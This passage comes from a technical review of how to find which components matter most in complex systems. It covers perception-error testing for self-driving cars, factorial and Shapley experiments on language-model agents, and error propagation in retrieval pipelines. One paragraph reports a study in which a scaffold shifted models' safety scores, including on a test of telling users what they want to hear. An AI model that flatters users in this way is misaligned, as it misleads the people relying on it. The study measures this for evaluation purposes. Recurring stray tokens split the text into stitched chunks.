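Engineers can also use a coarse model to decide where a component most needs to be accurate. Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022) did this in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. A neural network detects other aircraft in camera images, and a controller then commands the aircraft carrying the camera to climb or descend.

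Corso and colleagues' risk function ρ(s, ε) is the expected future cost of making perception error ε in situation s. They assume that the controller acts on what it perceives and that later errors follow a rough statistical model. Because that model may be wrong, the analyst can average over only the worst outcomes. Calculating the function requires no images. They described each situation with a few numbers, such as the difference in altitude and the time until the two aircraft are too close horizontally, and computed the risk over a grid of situations.

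They then gave each situation the weight

w(s) = max ρ(s, ε) − ρ(s, 0),

where the maximum runs over the possible errors. This is the risk with the worst error minus the risk with no error, so it resembles a Birnbaum importance calculated separately for every situation. The weight is low when the other aircraft is far away, and also when a collision has become unavoidable, since detecting the aircraft would no longer help. It is highest when there is just enough time to get out of the way.

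Corso and colleagues trained one set of detectors on images spread evenly over the possible positions of the other aircraft, and another on images chosen according to these weights. They tested both in 1,000 simulated encounters that would end in a near mid-air collision if neither aircraft reacted. The weighted images reduced near collisions by 33%. Adding a penalty for risky errors during training increased the reduction to 37%, but the penalty alone helped only slightly, so most of the benefit came from the choice of images.

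The choice of data mattered even more when there was very little of it. In a smaller experiment, a controller had to keep a pendulum upright using camera images, and the perception system had only 50 training examples. The pendulum stayed up for an average of 152 out of 500 time steps when the examples were evenly spread, and for all 500 in every trial when they were weighted.

These experiments support concentrating effort where the coarse model shows the greatest effect on the whole system. But the effort went into training, and tests chosen with the same weights might not find more faults. The aircraft study covered only missed detections and aircraft flying in straight lines. Corso and colleagues say systems designed this way still need separate safety tests.

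### Making rare crashes common

If a perception system is fairly accurate, ordinary simulations may never produce a crash. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, studied a car that must brake when the car ahead stops abruptly. They replaced the car's camera software with a *perception error model*, a small model that predicts how likely the software is to detect a vehicle, given the vehicle's type, its position and how much of it is hidden. They trained it on the real software's results for 37,498 road users in real traffic photographs. With this model, the simulator didn't need to produce realistic images.

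To get crashes, they made missed detections more frequent in the simulation and corrected for this afterwards, a technique called importance sampling. If a sequence of misses is a thousand times as likely in the simulation as in the error model, a resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. The sampler learned when to cause misses over ten rounds of 100 simulations, using the most dangerous runs of each round to guide the next. By the end, it left detection almost unchanged while the cars were far apart and reduced it as the gap closed.

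In 10,000 ordinary simulations, the car never crashed. With the trained sampler, it crashed in 52 out of 100, and the estimated probability of a crash was about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. A cruder sampler, which simulated a missed detection of the vehicle half the time at every distance, caused crashes in 77 out of 100. But those crashes required such improbable sequences of missed detections that the estimated probability was only about 10⁻⁴⁸. The number of failures a test method produces is therefore a poor measure of the method if those failures would almost never happen.

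No one can check the estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ directly, and it probably depends too much on one assumption. The calculation multiplies the probabilities of successive misses, as if they were independent given the vehicle's type, position and visibility. Innes and Ramamoorthy give the example of a detector that misses 1% of images and has to miss 20 in a row to cause a crash. If the misses are independent, the probability of a crash is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. But if the detector misses a car because of its unusual paint, it will probably miss it in all 20 images, and the probability of a crash could be as high as 1%. The error model also leaves out weather and time of day, which could cause many misses in a row. The method is therefore more convincing for finding dangerous sequences than for calculating how often they occur.

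### From component error rates to crash rates

Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, avoid the independence assumption by assuming the worst. The probability of missing an obstacle in every image cannot be higher than the probability of missing it in any one of them. Suppose that a car meets fewer than 0.01 stationary obstacles per kilometre, and that in a given image within braking range its perception system misses fewer than 0.001 of them. The car then has fewer than

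0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵

collisions per kilometre, or one in 100,000 km. If each of the two limits holds with 95% confidence, the result holds with at least 90% confidence.

Combining perception tests with road records can greatly reduce the testing needed. To support a limit of one collision per million kilometres with 90% confidence, engineers would need about 16,000 perception tests and 26,500 km of road records. These amounts of data give an 80% chance of establishing each limit if the true rates are half the limits. Testing the whole car instead would take 2.3 million km without a collision. The road records also remain useful when engineers replace the perception system.

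The same data can show that a car is unsafe. To test this, Vaicenavicius and colleagues optimistically assume that misses are independent, and the car fails if it would still have too many collisions. If it would have too many only under the pessimistic assumption, testers need to study more closely how misses cluster. The example is deliberately simple, with a straight road, stationary obstacles and no harm from unnecessary braking. For systems whose workings nobody understands, they concede that brute-force testing may be the only way to reveal some rare combinations of conditions.

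Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, extend this reasoning to many hazards. They divide the acceptable probability of a crash among patterns that each combine a traffic scenario with a sequence of perception errors. One such pattern is waiting to turn left and failing to see an oncoming car. Each pattern contributes

P(scenario) × P(errors, given the scenario) × P(crash, given both).

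Engineers can use the contributions to decide which patterns to work on first and to design more relevant component tests, which might count only missed vehicles within 20 metres. After retraining the perception system, they need to remeasure only its error rates. Salay and colleagues also let the link between single errors and sequences of errors depend on the cause. Errors due to rain may be independent from one image to the next, but errors due to a car's reflective surface will persist.

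Their calculation also reserves part of the total for patterns that nobody has listed, which most coarse models leave out. They cite a possible basis for the size of this part: a US catalogue of scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported crashes of cars and other light vehicles, which would leave 0.6% for unlisted patterns. However, the catalogue describes crashes by human drivers, and an automated car may crash in situations that people handle easily.

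Independence matters even more when a system has backup sensors. Werling and colleagues describe a car that brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times respectively. If their misses are independent, the car fails to brake in about 1.1 out of 100,000 encounters, and confirming this by testing the whole system would take about 100,000 successful stops. But if the second sensor's only miss happened in the same encounter as one of the third sensor's, the car failed to brake once in 1,000 encounters, about 90 times the calculated rate. Testers therefore need to record in which encounters each sensor missed the pedestrian, as well as how many times it did.

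### Repeating the analysis during development

Werling and colleagues' framework comes from the development of BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. The system works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Engineers first run experiments to find which conditions affect each sensor. They then connect the sensors and conditions in a Bayesian network, simulate the risk of injury, and use sensitivity analysis to decide whether to change the design or collect more data. They repeat this until they have included all the relevant evidence and the total risk is acceptable.

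In an example with artificial data, engineers want to know which conditions affect the distance at which a sensor detects another car. Changing four conditions one at a time, in 100 runs, identifies two that matter. Testing all 16 combinations, in 96 runs, also identifies a third, the other car's angle, which matters only at high speed. An additional screening rule is that engineers should keep a condition with a weak effect if it affects several backup sensors, since it could make them fail together.

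In another example, a car from the next lane partly blocks the road. The simulated rate of severe injuries is about seven times the rate for human drivers. The sensitivity analysis shows that the automated car's own speed accounts for most of the risk and that more precise braking control would hardly reduce it. The engineers therefore limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane. The numbers are illustrative, but the example shows how the analysis can steer engineers away from improving a component that might have seemed the obvious choice.

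Engineers using the framework start with simple, cautious assumptions, find the ones that contribute most to the estimated risk, and replace only those with better models. This saves work, but Werling and colleagues warn that cautious assumptions do not always make the final estimate cautious. In their experience, the estimated risk usually fell from round to round but sometimes rose when new data replaced an assumption, which meant the earlier models had been too optimistic in places.

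BMW used the framework in obtaining regulatory approval, so it is practical for at least one commercial system. Werling and colleagues report that the cars perform as expected on the road, but they give no crash figures and do not compare the framework with other ways of using the same effort.

### Corrupting what the controller receives

The experiments by Corso and colleagues and by Innes and Ramamoorthy covered only missed detections, but a car may also brake or swerve for an object that doesn't exist. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, included such phantom objects among six types of error. They altered the information that perception passes to control, regardless of which sensor or algorithm might have caused the error. Testers can likewise alter the passages that a retriever sends to a language model.

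One study ran 18,356 simulations of cars crossing an intersection without traffic lights, 9,661 of them with injected errors. Missed objects, blind regions, phantom objects, delays and errors in an object's direction all significantly increased the odds of a collision. The sixth type of error, linear drift, did not, but it reduced the smallest distance between the car and other vehicles. Screening only for collisions would have excluded linear drift from further testing, even though it made the crossing less safe and might cause collisions in denser traffic.

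Because this method does not depend on the sensors, testers can use it to compare cars with different designs. Like Birnbaum importance, it measures how much harm an error does once it occurs. To rank the errors by risk, testers also need to know how often a particular car makes each one, which may vary by intersection.

### Driving systems trained end to end

All these experiments need a boundary between perception and control. Some newer driving systems use a single neural network to turn camera images directly into a path or steering commands. Such a network may have no list of detected objects to corrupt, so an experimenter cannot inject a missed pedestrian in the same way.

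Testers can still corrupt the network's inputs and outputs. Nascimento and colleagues cite tools that simulate camera failures and measure their effect on driving software. Testers can also inject some of DriveFI's faults, such as a sudden jump to full throttle, but not those that change an obstacle's class. Input faults can show that a dirty lens makes the car crash, but not whether the network failed to detect a pedestrian or detected one and chose the wrong path, so they give engineers less guidance about what to fix.

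Calculating crash rates from component error rates also becomes harder. A tester could replace the rate of perception errors in Salay and colleagues' formula with the rate of dangerous manoeuvres in each scenario. But measuring that rate requires running the whole driving system, which removes much of the saving from testing components separately.

Some end-to-end networks produce a list of objects alongside the car's path. Corrupting the list is informative only if the network uses it to calculate the path. If the list is a separate output, deleting a pedestrian from it will not change how the car drives, and a tester could wrongly conclude that missed pedestrians are harmless.

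A coarse model of the traffic is still useful because the safety margin δ depends on positions and speeds, not on how the software works. In the DriveFI experiments, the hazardous faults occurred in about 1% of the frames. Someone testing an end-to-end system could look for similar moments, when the car has little room to stop, and concentrate the simulated camera failures there.

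## Controlled experiments that swap components of AI systems

Fault injection measures how much a worse component harms the system. A team choosing what to improve also needs to know how much a better one would help. If the components are separate programs, the team can replace one, run the whole system on the same inputs and compare the scores. This doesn't require a coarse model, but each replacement requires another round of end-to-end tests.

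### Correcting one stage at a time

An early experiment of this kind had people do the work of the better component. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) studied a system that captioned photographs in three stages. A visual detector listed the objects and activities in the picture, using a vocabulary of 1,000 words. A language model wrote 500 possible captions from the list, without access to the picture. A reranker then picked the caption that best matched the picture.

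Paid online workers corrected the output of a stage for 1,000 pictures. The later stages then ran on the corrected output, and workers rated the new captions.

| Corrected stage | Satisfactory captions | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 18% |
| Language model | 59.3% | 3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 27% |
| All three | 86.9% | 50% |

The system's designers had expected the detector to matter more than the reranker. Correcting and rating all three stages cost $1,850, far less than months of engineering on the wrong component would cost.

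Some corrections made the captions worse. In a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. After workers removed that word, the language model wrote about a person, because its statistics made a teddy bear with glasses improbable. Correcting only the activities lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%. With 1,000 pictures, that drop could be chance, but it suggests that better activity detection would do little to improve the captions without a better language model.

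These gains are estimates of improvement potential, the gain from making a component perfect, but "perfect" meant something different at each stage. Workers could delete implausible or clumsy captions from the language model's list but could not write better ones, so the 3% measures only the value of filtering. A better language model might have gained much more. The reranker may have had an advantage because people both chose the best of ten captions and rated captions, which are almost the same task. The experiment is good evidence that the designers underestimated the reranker, but it only weakly supports the conclusion that the language model hardly mattered.

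The three separate gains add up to 27.5 percentage points, close to the 29.1 gained by correcting everything. The stages therefore look almost independent, but positive and negative interactions could have cancelled out. Results for pairs of stages would have shown whether they did, but Nushi and colleagues report none.

### Changing several components at once

A *factorial design* includes the pairs, because it tests every combination of the chosen versions. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) describes a small one for an agent that translates mathematics into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The agent can use three tools: a specialised translation model, error messages from Lean, and a search tool. Switching each tool on or off gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 configurations.

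The *main effect* of the search tool is the average score of the four configurations with it minus the average score of the four without it. To check whether the search tool and the error messages interact, the experimenter computes the effect of the search tool with the messages on and again with them off, then compares the two. Every run contributes to every estimate, so the design needs relatively few runs. With five two-version components and no interactions, changing one component at a time takes almost three times as many runs to measure each main effect as precisely.

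Lukassen, Weisser and colleagues (2026), in *CAFE*, present a software tool that plans and analyses such experiments. They tested it on a question-answering pipeline in which they knew some of the answers in advance. The pipeline had three factors:

- retrieval, with three versions: none, the two best-matching paragraphs from a collection of about 500, or the two that a language model picked from the best twelve
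- the language model that wrote the answer, in three sizes
- a dummy step, on or off, that returned the answer unchanged.

The resulting 18 configurations each answered 50 questions that require facts from two different paragraphs, and another language model graded the 900 answers from 0 (wrong) to 2 (fully correct). Removing retrieval was the planted effect, because a model without the paragraphs was bound to do worse. These are the average scores across both settings of the dummy:

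| Retrieval | Gemma 3 4B | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.77 | 1.13 |
| Best two | 1.30 | 1.54 | 1.61 |
| Two picked from twelve | 1.59 | 1.75 | 1.78 |

The analysis recovered the planted effect. Lukassen and colleagues measure effects by *partial η²*, the share of variance that a factor explains after excluding the variance due to the other factors. It was 0.228 for retrieval, 0.052 for the choice of model, and practically zero for the dummy.

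Retrieval and model size also interacted, with a partial η² of 0.019. Without retrieval, the largest model scored 0.77 points more than the smallest. With the best retrieval, the difference was only 0.19, probably because even a small model can find the answer when given the right paragraph. A team that compared models without retrieval would greatly overestimate the benefit of a larger model in the finished product.

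The size of the retrieval effect depends on including a version that no one would release. When only the two working retrievers are compared, retrieval and model size have about equal main effects. Both rankings are correct, but the first is useful for deciding whether the assistant needs retrieval, and the second for deciding whether to spend the next month on the retriever or the model.

The dummy is a check for false alarms. The average score was 1.32 with it on and 1.30 with it off, and the analysis correctly found no significant difference. One such result proves little, since a valid test at the usual 5% threshold gives it 95% of the time. So Lukassen and colleagues also shuffled the 900 grades at random 500 times, and the tool reported false effects at a rate of 4.9%, close to the intended 5%.

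A dummy also shows how large a gap chance can produce, because its two settings amount to two runs of the same system. The largest such gap was 0.08, between scores of 1.50 and 1.58. With the best retrieval, the 120-billion-parameter model scored only 0.03 higher than the 20-billion-parameter one, so the experiment gives no good reason to pay for the larger model.

The test was easy for the tool because the planted effect was large and the grader had a reference answer for every question. On a sample of 61 answers, the grader agreed with two human experts about as well as they agreed with each other, but agreement would probably be lower for qualities such as tone. The software also warned that its significance values were unstable because it could not estimate how much the questions differed in difficulty.

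An experimenter who doubts the grader can vary it too. *EO-Agents* (2026) describes a pipeline that proposes research ideas about satellite data, and tries each of two language models in three roles, including the judge. The experiment can then show whether higher scores come from better ideas or from a more generous judge.

### An agent with 432 configurations

Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, ran a much larger factorial experiment on a coding agent. Each of its four tasks came with a published scientific model, such as one that predicts how RNA molecules fold. The agent had to find the right model, prepare the data and write the code to run it. The experiment varied five parts of the agent's set-up:

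- task information, from none to a complete recipe (four levels)
- whether the agent wrote out its reasoning and kept it for later steps (three levels)
- how firmly the prompt told it to check its answer (four levels)
- a time limit of 5, 10 or 20 minutes
- the language model, in three sizes of Qwen3.5.

That makes 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 432 configurations per task. Running each configuration five times on each of four tasks took 8,640 runs. The language models for these runs would have cost about $2,000 at list prices.

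On three of the tasks, the scientific model did better than the language model alone, and the score was the share of that gap the agent closed. Run-to-run variation accounted for about 61% of the variance in this score among all completed runs, and about 54% among runs that clearly beat a trivial answer. Five runs are therefore too few to judge one configuration. On the hardest task, estimating the redshift of galaxies, the margin of error for a configuration's average was almost as large as the gap between a trivial answer and the scientific model.

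Main effects are much more reliable because they average over many configurations. Each level of task information had 540 runs per task. The table shows the difference in average score between the best and worst levels of each part, divided by the typical run-to-run variation.

| Part | DNA task | Galaxy task | RNA task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task information | 1.93 | 1.45 | 1.50 |
| Language model | 0.70 | 0.17 | 1.25 |
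| Reasoning | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Time limit | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Instruction to check | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

Task information ranked first on every task, and it stayed first in at least 99% of the samples when Wiedmann and colleagues resampled the runs at random. But on the galaxy task, almost all of the effect came from the complete recipe. Every completed run with the recipe matched the scientific model's accuracy. Without it, the agent did about equally badly whether it had no information, the name of the right model, or the name and loading instructions. If the experiment had left out the recipe, task information would have ranked near the bottom for that task.

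Giving the agents more information could also make them less accurate. The fourth task was a set of astronomy questions on which the language model alone scored 97% and the scientific model 67%. The agents should have ignored the scientific model, but they used it in 99.8% of runs. The recipe, which explained how to run the scientific model, lowered their accuracy from about 71% to 62%.

The effect of extra time depended on the language model. Raising the limit from 5 to 20 minutes lowered the average share of the gap closed by 0.07 for the smallest model and 0.03 for the middle one, and raised it by about 0.03 for the largest. Wiedmann and colleagues suggest that a weak agent uses the extra time to continue with a bad approach. But part of the drop occurred because runs that hit the limit got no score, so a longer limit let more weak runs finish and enter the average. The smallest model's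 drop disappeared when the comparison included only configurations with at least three finished runs at every time limit. Counting unfinished runs as failures, which they are for a user, would make extra time look more useful.

The experimenters then repeated the design with Claude Sonnet 5, a commercial model from Anthropic. The time limit, which had ranked third on average, now ranked first on all three tasks, with effects between 1.6 and 1.9, compared with 0.1 to 0.5 for the largest Qwen model. Claude took fewer steps per minute than the Qwen models and spent more of its time running code, so faster text generation does not explain the difference. A team that had ranked the parts with Qwen and then switched to Claude would have been working on the wrong part. A new language model is therefore a good reason to repeat the sensitivity analysis, even if nothing else in the system changes.

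A component may also rank low because the experiment tested a weak version of it. Telling the agent to check its answer had almost no effect, and about three quarters of runs checked only the format. Wiedmann and colleagues then gave two of the models a tool that scored an answer on request. The average share of the gap closed rose from 0.82 to 0.92 for the middle Qwen model and from 0.87 to 0.89 for the other model. These gains are an upper estimate, because the tool used the correct answers, which a real product would not have. But an evaluator who ruled out answer checking after the first experiment would have missed them.

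### Averages that hide opposite effects

Other experiments have found components that help one language model and harm another. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five optional agent components: planning, tools, memory, step-by-step reasoning and reflection. Scores ranged from 0 to 1. Adding reflection to an agent with tools lowered its score by 0.07 when the agent used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and raised it by 0.07 when it used a 70-billion-parameter one. Both figures come from single runs on 100 questions. Over ten runs with the smaller model, the average drop was 0.04.

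Those repeats also show why one run of each configuration is not enough to identify the best one. The agent with tools alone scored highest of the 32, at 0.284, but its average over ten runs was 0.233. The best score in a large set is usually partly luck. The same problem affects designs without repeats, such as the 144 single runs of coding agents in *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026). Such designs can support conclusions about main effects, but not about which configuration is best.

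*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three kinds of *scaffold*, the software that feeds a model its inputs and combines its outputs. The choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variance in the results, so a screen based on variance would probably exclude it from further testing. But one scaffold, which splits a question between several calls to the model, lowered the measured safety rate by 7.3 percentage points. Its effect on the variance was small because pass-or-fail results vary so much from question to question that even a seven-point drop in one of four set-ups adds little to the total.

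Some changes were also larger than the average. On a test of whether models tell users what they want to hear, the same scaffold lowered the safety rate of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8. Part of the effect came from a change in the test itself, because the scaffold usually removed the multiple-choice options before passing the question on. Switching the same questions between multiple-choice and open answers could change a score by 5 to 20 points. The results are therefore weak evidence that scaffolds make models more dangerous, but they still give a strong reason not to apply a bare model's safety score to a product.

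### Shapley values for an agent's modules

With a full factorial experiment, an evaluator can also compute exact Shapley values, which average a component's contribution over all the orders in which the components could be added. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this for agents with separate modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection in *Who's the MVP?*. Their benchmark, CapaBench, starts with a small Llama model in all four roles, then substitutes a stronger model in every possible combination of roles, which makes 16 configurations. They tested nine models on more than 1,500 tasks.

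The most important module depended on the task. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet in all four roles, success on mathematics problems rose from 18.0% to 83.4%. By Shapley value, action contributed 44 points of this gain, reasoning 13, and planning and reflection 4 each. On command-line tasks, reasoning contributed 46 of the roughly 60 points gained and action only 7. An overall ranking of the modules would therefore mislead a team whose users mostly need help with one kind of task.

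Replacing one module at a time could also have been misleading. On the algebra problems, using Claude only for planning lowered the success rate from 21.6% to 18.4%. The drop was eight problems out of 250 and may be chance, but it doesn't suggest that better planning helps. Over all combinations on the mathematics tasks, though, better planning added about four points. Better planning may help little when the agent can't carry out the plan.

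Adding Shapley values from different models does not reliably predict how well their modules will work together. Yang and colleagues used these values to assemble mixed agents, with modules from different models. For online shopping, the highest values for the modules came from three different models and added up to a predicted gain of 36 percentage points, but the mixed agent gained 17. It still scored 43%, compared with 38% for the best single model. In mathematics, the mixed agent scored 84%, below the best single model's 87%. The shortfall could be due to interactions between the models or to luck, since the highest of nine noisy estimates is usually too high.

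The values also depend on the model that fills the remaining roles. Yang and colleagues repeated one set of tasks with GPT-3.5 Turbo in place of the small Llama model and checked whether pairs of tested models kept their order. The order held for 92% of pairs for reasoning and 86% for action, but only 58% for reflection, where chance alone would give about 50%. The rankings were therefore fairly stable for reasoning and action, which made the large contributions, but close to meaningless for reflection.

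### Individual strength and strength in combination

A component's score when tested alone, which many teams use to choose components, can be a poor guide to how much it contributes to the whole system. In *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied groups of language models that answer questions together. They scored 16 small models individually, then removed each one from the group and recorded how far the group's score fell. Across six ways of combining the models and two sets of questions, the correlation between the two measures was always below 0.18. At a correlation of 0.18, individual scores explain about 3% of the variation in the models' contributions.

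This result may not apply widely. The 16 models were the best of a larger collection, so their individual scores probably differed less than those of randomly chosen models, which tends to lower a correlation. Removing one of 16 models that do the same job may also change the group's score so little that the measured change is mostly noise. In the same study, groups of top-ranked models beat groups drawn at random, so individual strength did matter when the differences were larger.

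CapaBench, by contrast, found that component tests agreed fairly well with results from the whole system. Yang and colleagues collected 2,180 single steps from successful algebra runs, had each model perform them in isolation, and used another model to grade the results. The grades correlated with the Shapley values at 0.81 for planning, 0.77 for reasoning and 0.67 for action. The models ranged from very weak to very strong, and each module had its own job, so component tests may be good enough to reject a poor planner, but choosing between several good models requires tests in the actual system.

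### How the number of configurations grows

The main drawback of a full factorial design is its size, since k components with two versions each give 2ᵏ configurations. An evaluator who only wants main effects and pairwise interactions has far fewer quantities to estimate: one average, k main effects and k(k − 1)/2 pairwise interactions. The experiment needs at least one configuration for each.

| Components | Full design | Minimum for main effects and pairs | Minimum for main effects |
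|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 16 | 6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 56 | 11 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 211 | 21 |

At 500 questions per configuration, a full design for ten components takes 512,000 answers, while the smallest design that estimates main effects and pairwise interactions takes 28,000. The agent experiment by Wiedmann and colleagues, whose parts have more than two levels, used 432 configurations. Estimating main effects and pairwise interactions would have needed at least 70, and main effects alone at least 13. Adding a sixth part with three levels would increase the full design from 432 configurations to 1,296, but the minimum for main effects and pairwise interactions only from 70 to 96.

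Testing more configurations does not require proportionally more answers, because the precision of a main effect depends mostly on the total number of answers. An evaluator could give each of 1,024 configurations only five questions. This works if switching configurations just requires changing a setting. If each configuration requires rebuilding a document index or retraining a model, a design with fewer configurations is better.

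### What fractional designs save and hide

A *fractional factorial design* tests a carefully chosen part of the full set of combinations. *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025), a set of university course slides, illustrates the danger of a poor choice with a chemical experiment in which the temperature and the amount of catalyst always change together. No analysis can show which of them changed the yield. The same problem would arise if a team tested its new retriever only with its new language model.

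Good fractions avoid such obvious confusion between two components, but they still mix some effects. If each input in the earlier example, Y = X1 + 2·X2·X3, is either −1 or +1, the full design has eight configurations. One possible half contains the four whose three inputs multiply to +1.

| X1 | X2 | X3 | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 3 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −3 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −3 |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 3 |

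In all four rows, X1 equals X2 × X3, so the main effect of X1 can't be separated from the interaction between X2 and X3. The average of Y is 3 when X1 is high and −3 when it is low, a difference of 6, although the true effect of X1 is 2. X2 and X3 appear to have no effect. In the other half of the design, the difference would be −2, and X1 would appear harmful.

Statisticians grade fractions by their *resolution*, which describes how badly effects mix. At resolution III, as in this example, main effects mix with interactions between two components. At resolution IV, main effects don't mix with two-component interactions, but some of those interactions mix with each other. At resolution V, two-component interactions mix only with interactions between three or more components.

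*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) describes a resolution IV design that tests four optional components of an agent in eight configurations instead of 16. The eight did not include the combination that the main effects predicted to be best, so the experimenters tested it separately. This is a sensible precaution with any fractional design, since the prediction could be wrong. Two of the four components used the same validation program, so the measured effect of one partly included the effect of the other, and choosing a different fraction could not have fixed this.

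With five components, 16 of the 32 configurations are enough for a resolution V design. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) uses such a design to study five techniques for training small language models, with two training runs per configuration. Every configuration in the design has an odd number of techniques switched on, so the plain model, which has none, is not included. An evaluator who wants to know how much each technique adds to a plain model has to test that model separately, as the experimenters did.

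Liu's full experiment shows that a half fraction can lose little information. Tools raised the average score by about 0.16, both across all 32 configurations and across only the 16 with an odd number of components. The five main effects alone explained 92% of the variance between the configurations' scores, and adding interactions between pairs of components made predictions worse. Liu also found tentative signs of an interaction between tools and two other components. In the half fraction, it would look like an interaction between the two remaining components.

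*Fractional Factorial Designs for Experiments With Factors at Two and Three Levels* (Connor and Young, 1961) provides designs for testing components that have two or three versions. These designs can estimate each main effect and pairwise interaction separately, assuming that interactions among three or more components are negligible. A first screen can use a much smaller design. *TCARD* (2026) covers 15 optional prompt instructions with 21 of the 455 possible three-instruction prompts. This is enough to estimate the 15 main effects but not the 105 pairwise interactions.

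A small fraction therefore suits the first round of staged refinement if the evaluator expects main effects to dominate. A second round can test the doubtful cases. In the example with three inputs, running the other four configurations would reveal the mistake, because the apparent effect of X1 would change from 6 to −2. X2 and X3 would still have main effects of zero, so the evaluator should also check their interaction.

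## Measurements of how errors travel through running pipelines

Component-swapping experiments need new end-to-end tests for every configuration. A team with a system already in use can learn some of the same things from the system's logs. When the system answers the same question twice, the two runs often differ, and the team can compare the outputs of each component to find where the difference began and whether it grew or shrank before the final answer.

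Nilayam and Nayak designed QUIVER for this purpose. They collected more than 8,200 *traces*, which are records of what every component produced during a run, and compared over 32,000 pairs of them. The traces came from two commercial assistants for businesses, System P and System Q, and from a public pipeline that searches twice before it answers a question. Some pairs came from repeating the same question with no changes. In others, the experimenters had deliberately changed one component's output, as in the fault-injection experiments on vehicles.

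### The sensitivity of a connection

Different kinds of output need different measures of change. If a component picks a category, the change is 0 when both runs pick the same one and 1 when they don't. If it returns a set of passages, the change is the share of passages that appear in only one of the two runs. For example, two sets of 20 with 15 in common contain 25 different passages, 10 of which are in only one set, so the change is 0.4. If it writes free text, the change is the distance between numerical representations of the two texts' meanings.

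The sensitivity of the connection from component i to component j is then

σᵢⱼ = average of (change in j's output ÷ change in i's output),

taken over the pairs of runs in which i's output changed by more than 0.01. A connection with a value above 1 amplifies changes, and one with a value below 1 damps them.

In System P, a rewriter rephrases the user's question, a retriever looks for documents, a planner decides what to do next, and a composer writes the answer. Three connections lead from the rewriter to the answer by way of the documents and the plan:

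| Connection | Average ratio | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriter to retriever | 1.128 | 0.650 |
| Retriever to planner | 0.295 | 0.230 |
| Planner to composer | 1.069 | 0.537 |

To estimate the effect of the first component on the last, one multiplies the averages along the path:

1.128 × 0.295 × 1.069 ≈ 0.356.

If the rewritten questions in two runs differ by 0.20, the expected difference is 0.226 in the documents, 0.067 in the plan and 0.071 in the answer. The planner removes most of the difference, while the other two connections slightly increase it on average.

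### Do path products match measured effects?

Nilayam and Nayak also directly measured the rewriter's effect on the answer and got 0.366, which is within 3% of the product. For another component, which classifies the user's message, the product was 0.916 and the measured value was 0.879, a difference of 4%. They report only these two comparisons, both from System P.

The close match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rewriter also affects the answer through two other paths. It sends its output directly to the planner, and the composer reads the retrieved documents directly. The products for these paths are 0.317 and 0.353, but the comparison uses only the largest of the three products. If the three paths contributed separately, the total would be about 1.03, almost three times the measured effect. The paths probably overlap, since each ratio includes everything else that changed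 along with the upstream output.

Further checks using the published figures for the public pipeline show that multiplying the sensitivities along a path predicts some measured effects closely but overestimates others. The sensitivity is 3.230 from the first search query to the second, and 0.698 from the second query to the answer. Their product is 2.25, about twice the measured effect of the first query on the answer, which is 1.189. The product is also about twice the measured effect with a different search method. For the effect of the first query on the second set of search results, however, the products are within about 6% of the measurements with both search methods.

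Run-to-run variation may explain part of the mismatch. When the first query was almost identical in both runs, the second query still changed by 0.280 on average, compared with 0.312 over all pairs, so most of the change in the second query would have happened even if the first had not changed. If the first query changes by only 0.05 and the second by its usual 0.28, the ratio is 5.6, whether or not one change caused the other. A few such pairs can raise the average ratio a lot, and the median ratio for this connection was only 1.18.

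A second measure, *occurrence-lift*, helps to separate influence from noise. It is the probability that the downstream output changes when the upstream output has changed, minus the probability that it changes when the upstream output has not. For the rewriter and the retriever in System P it was 0.994, so the retrieved documents almost always changed when the question did, and almost never otherwise. For the message classifier and the planner it was only 0.041. The planner's output was almost as likely to change when the classifier's output stayed the same, even though the pair's sensitivity was 0.857. An evaluator who ranked components by sensitivity alone could spend a round of tests on a connection with very little influence.

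In System Q, these measurements led the team to try running the system without its reranker, the component that puts search results in order. The reranker varied about twice as much between repeated runs as any other component. The connection from one of the system's language models to the reranker had a sensitivity of 9.0, while the connection from the reranker to the final answer had only 0.34. Quality did not fall in the test, and the team removed the reranker permanently. Nilayam and Nayak report better and more consistent answers and shorter waiting times, but give no figures. The sensitivity of 9.0 may have been partly noise, but this did little harm because the team used it only to choose what to test.

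### Mostly damping, sometimes strong amplification

For the two connections in System P with average ratios just above 1, few individual pairs had ratios near the average. Between 52% and 65% of the pairs showed damping. Between 12% and 23% showed amplification by more than 1.5 times, and the largest ratios were around 7. Changing a single word in a question usually made little difference to the documents retrieved, but occasionally it replaced many of them.

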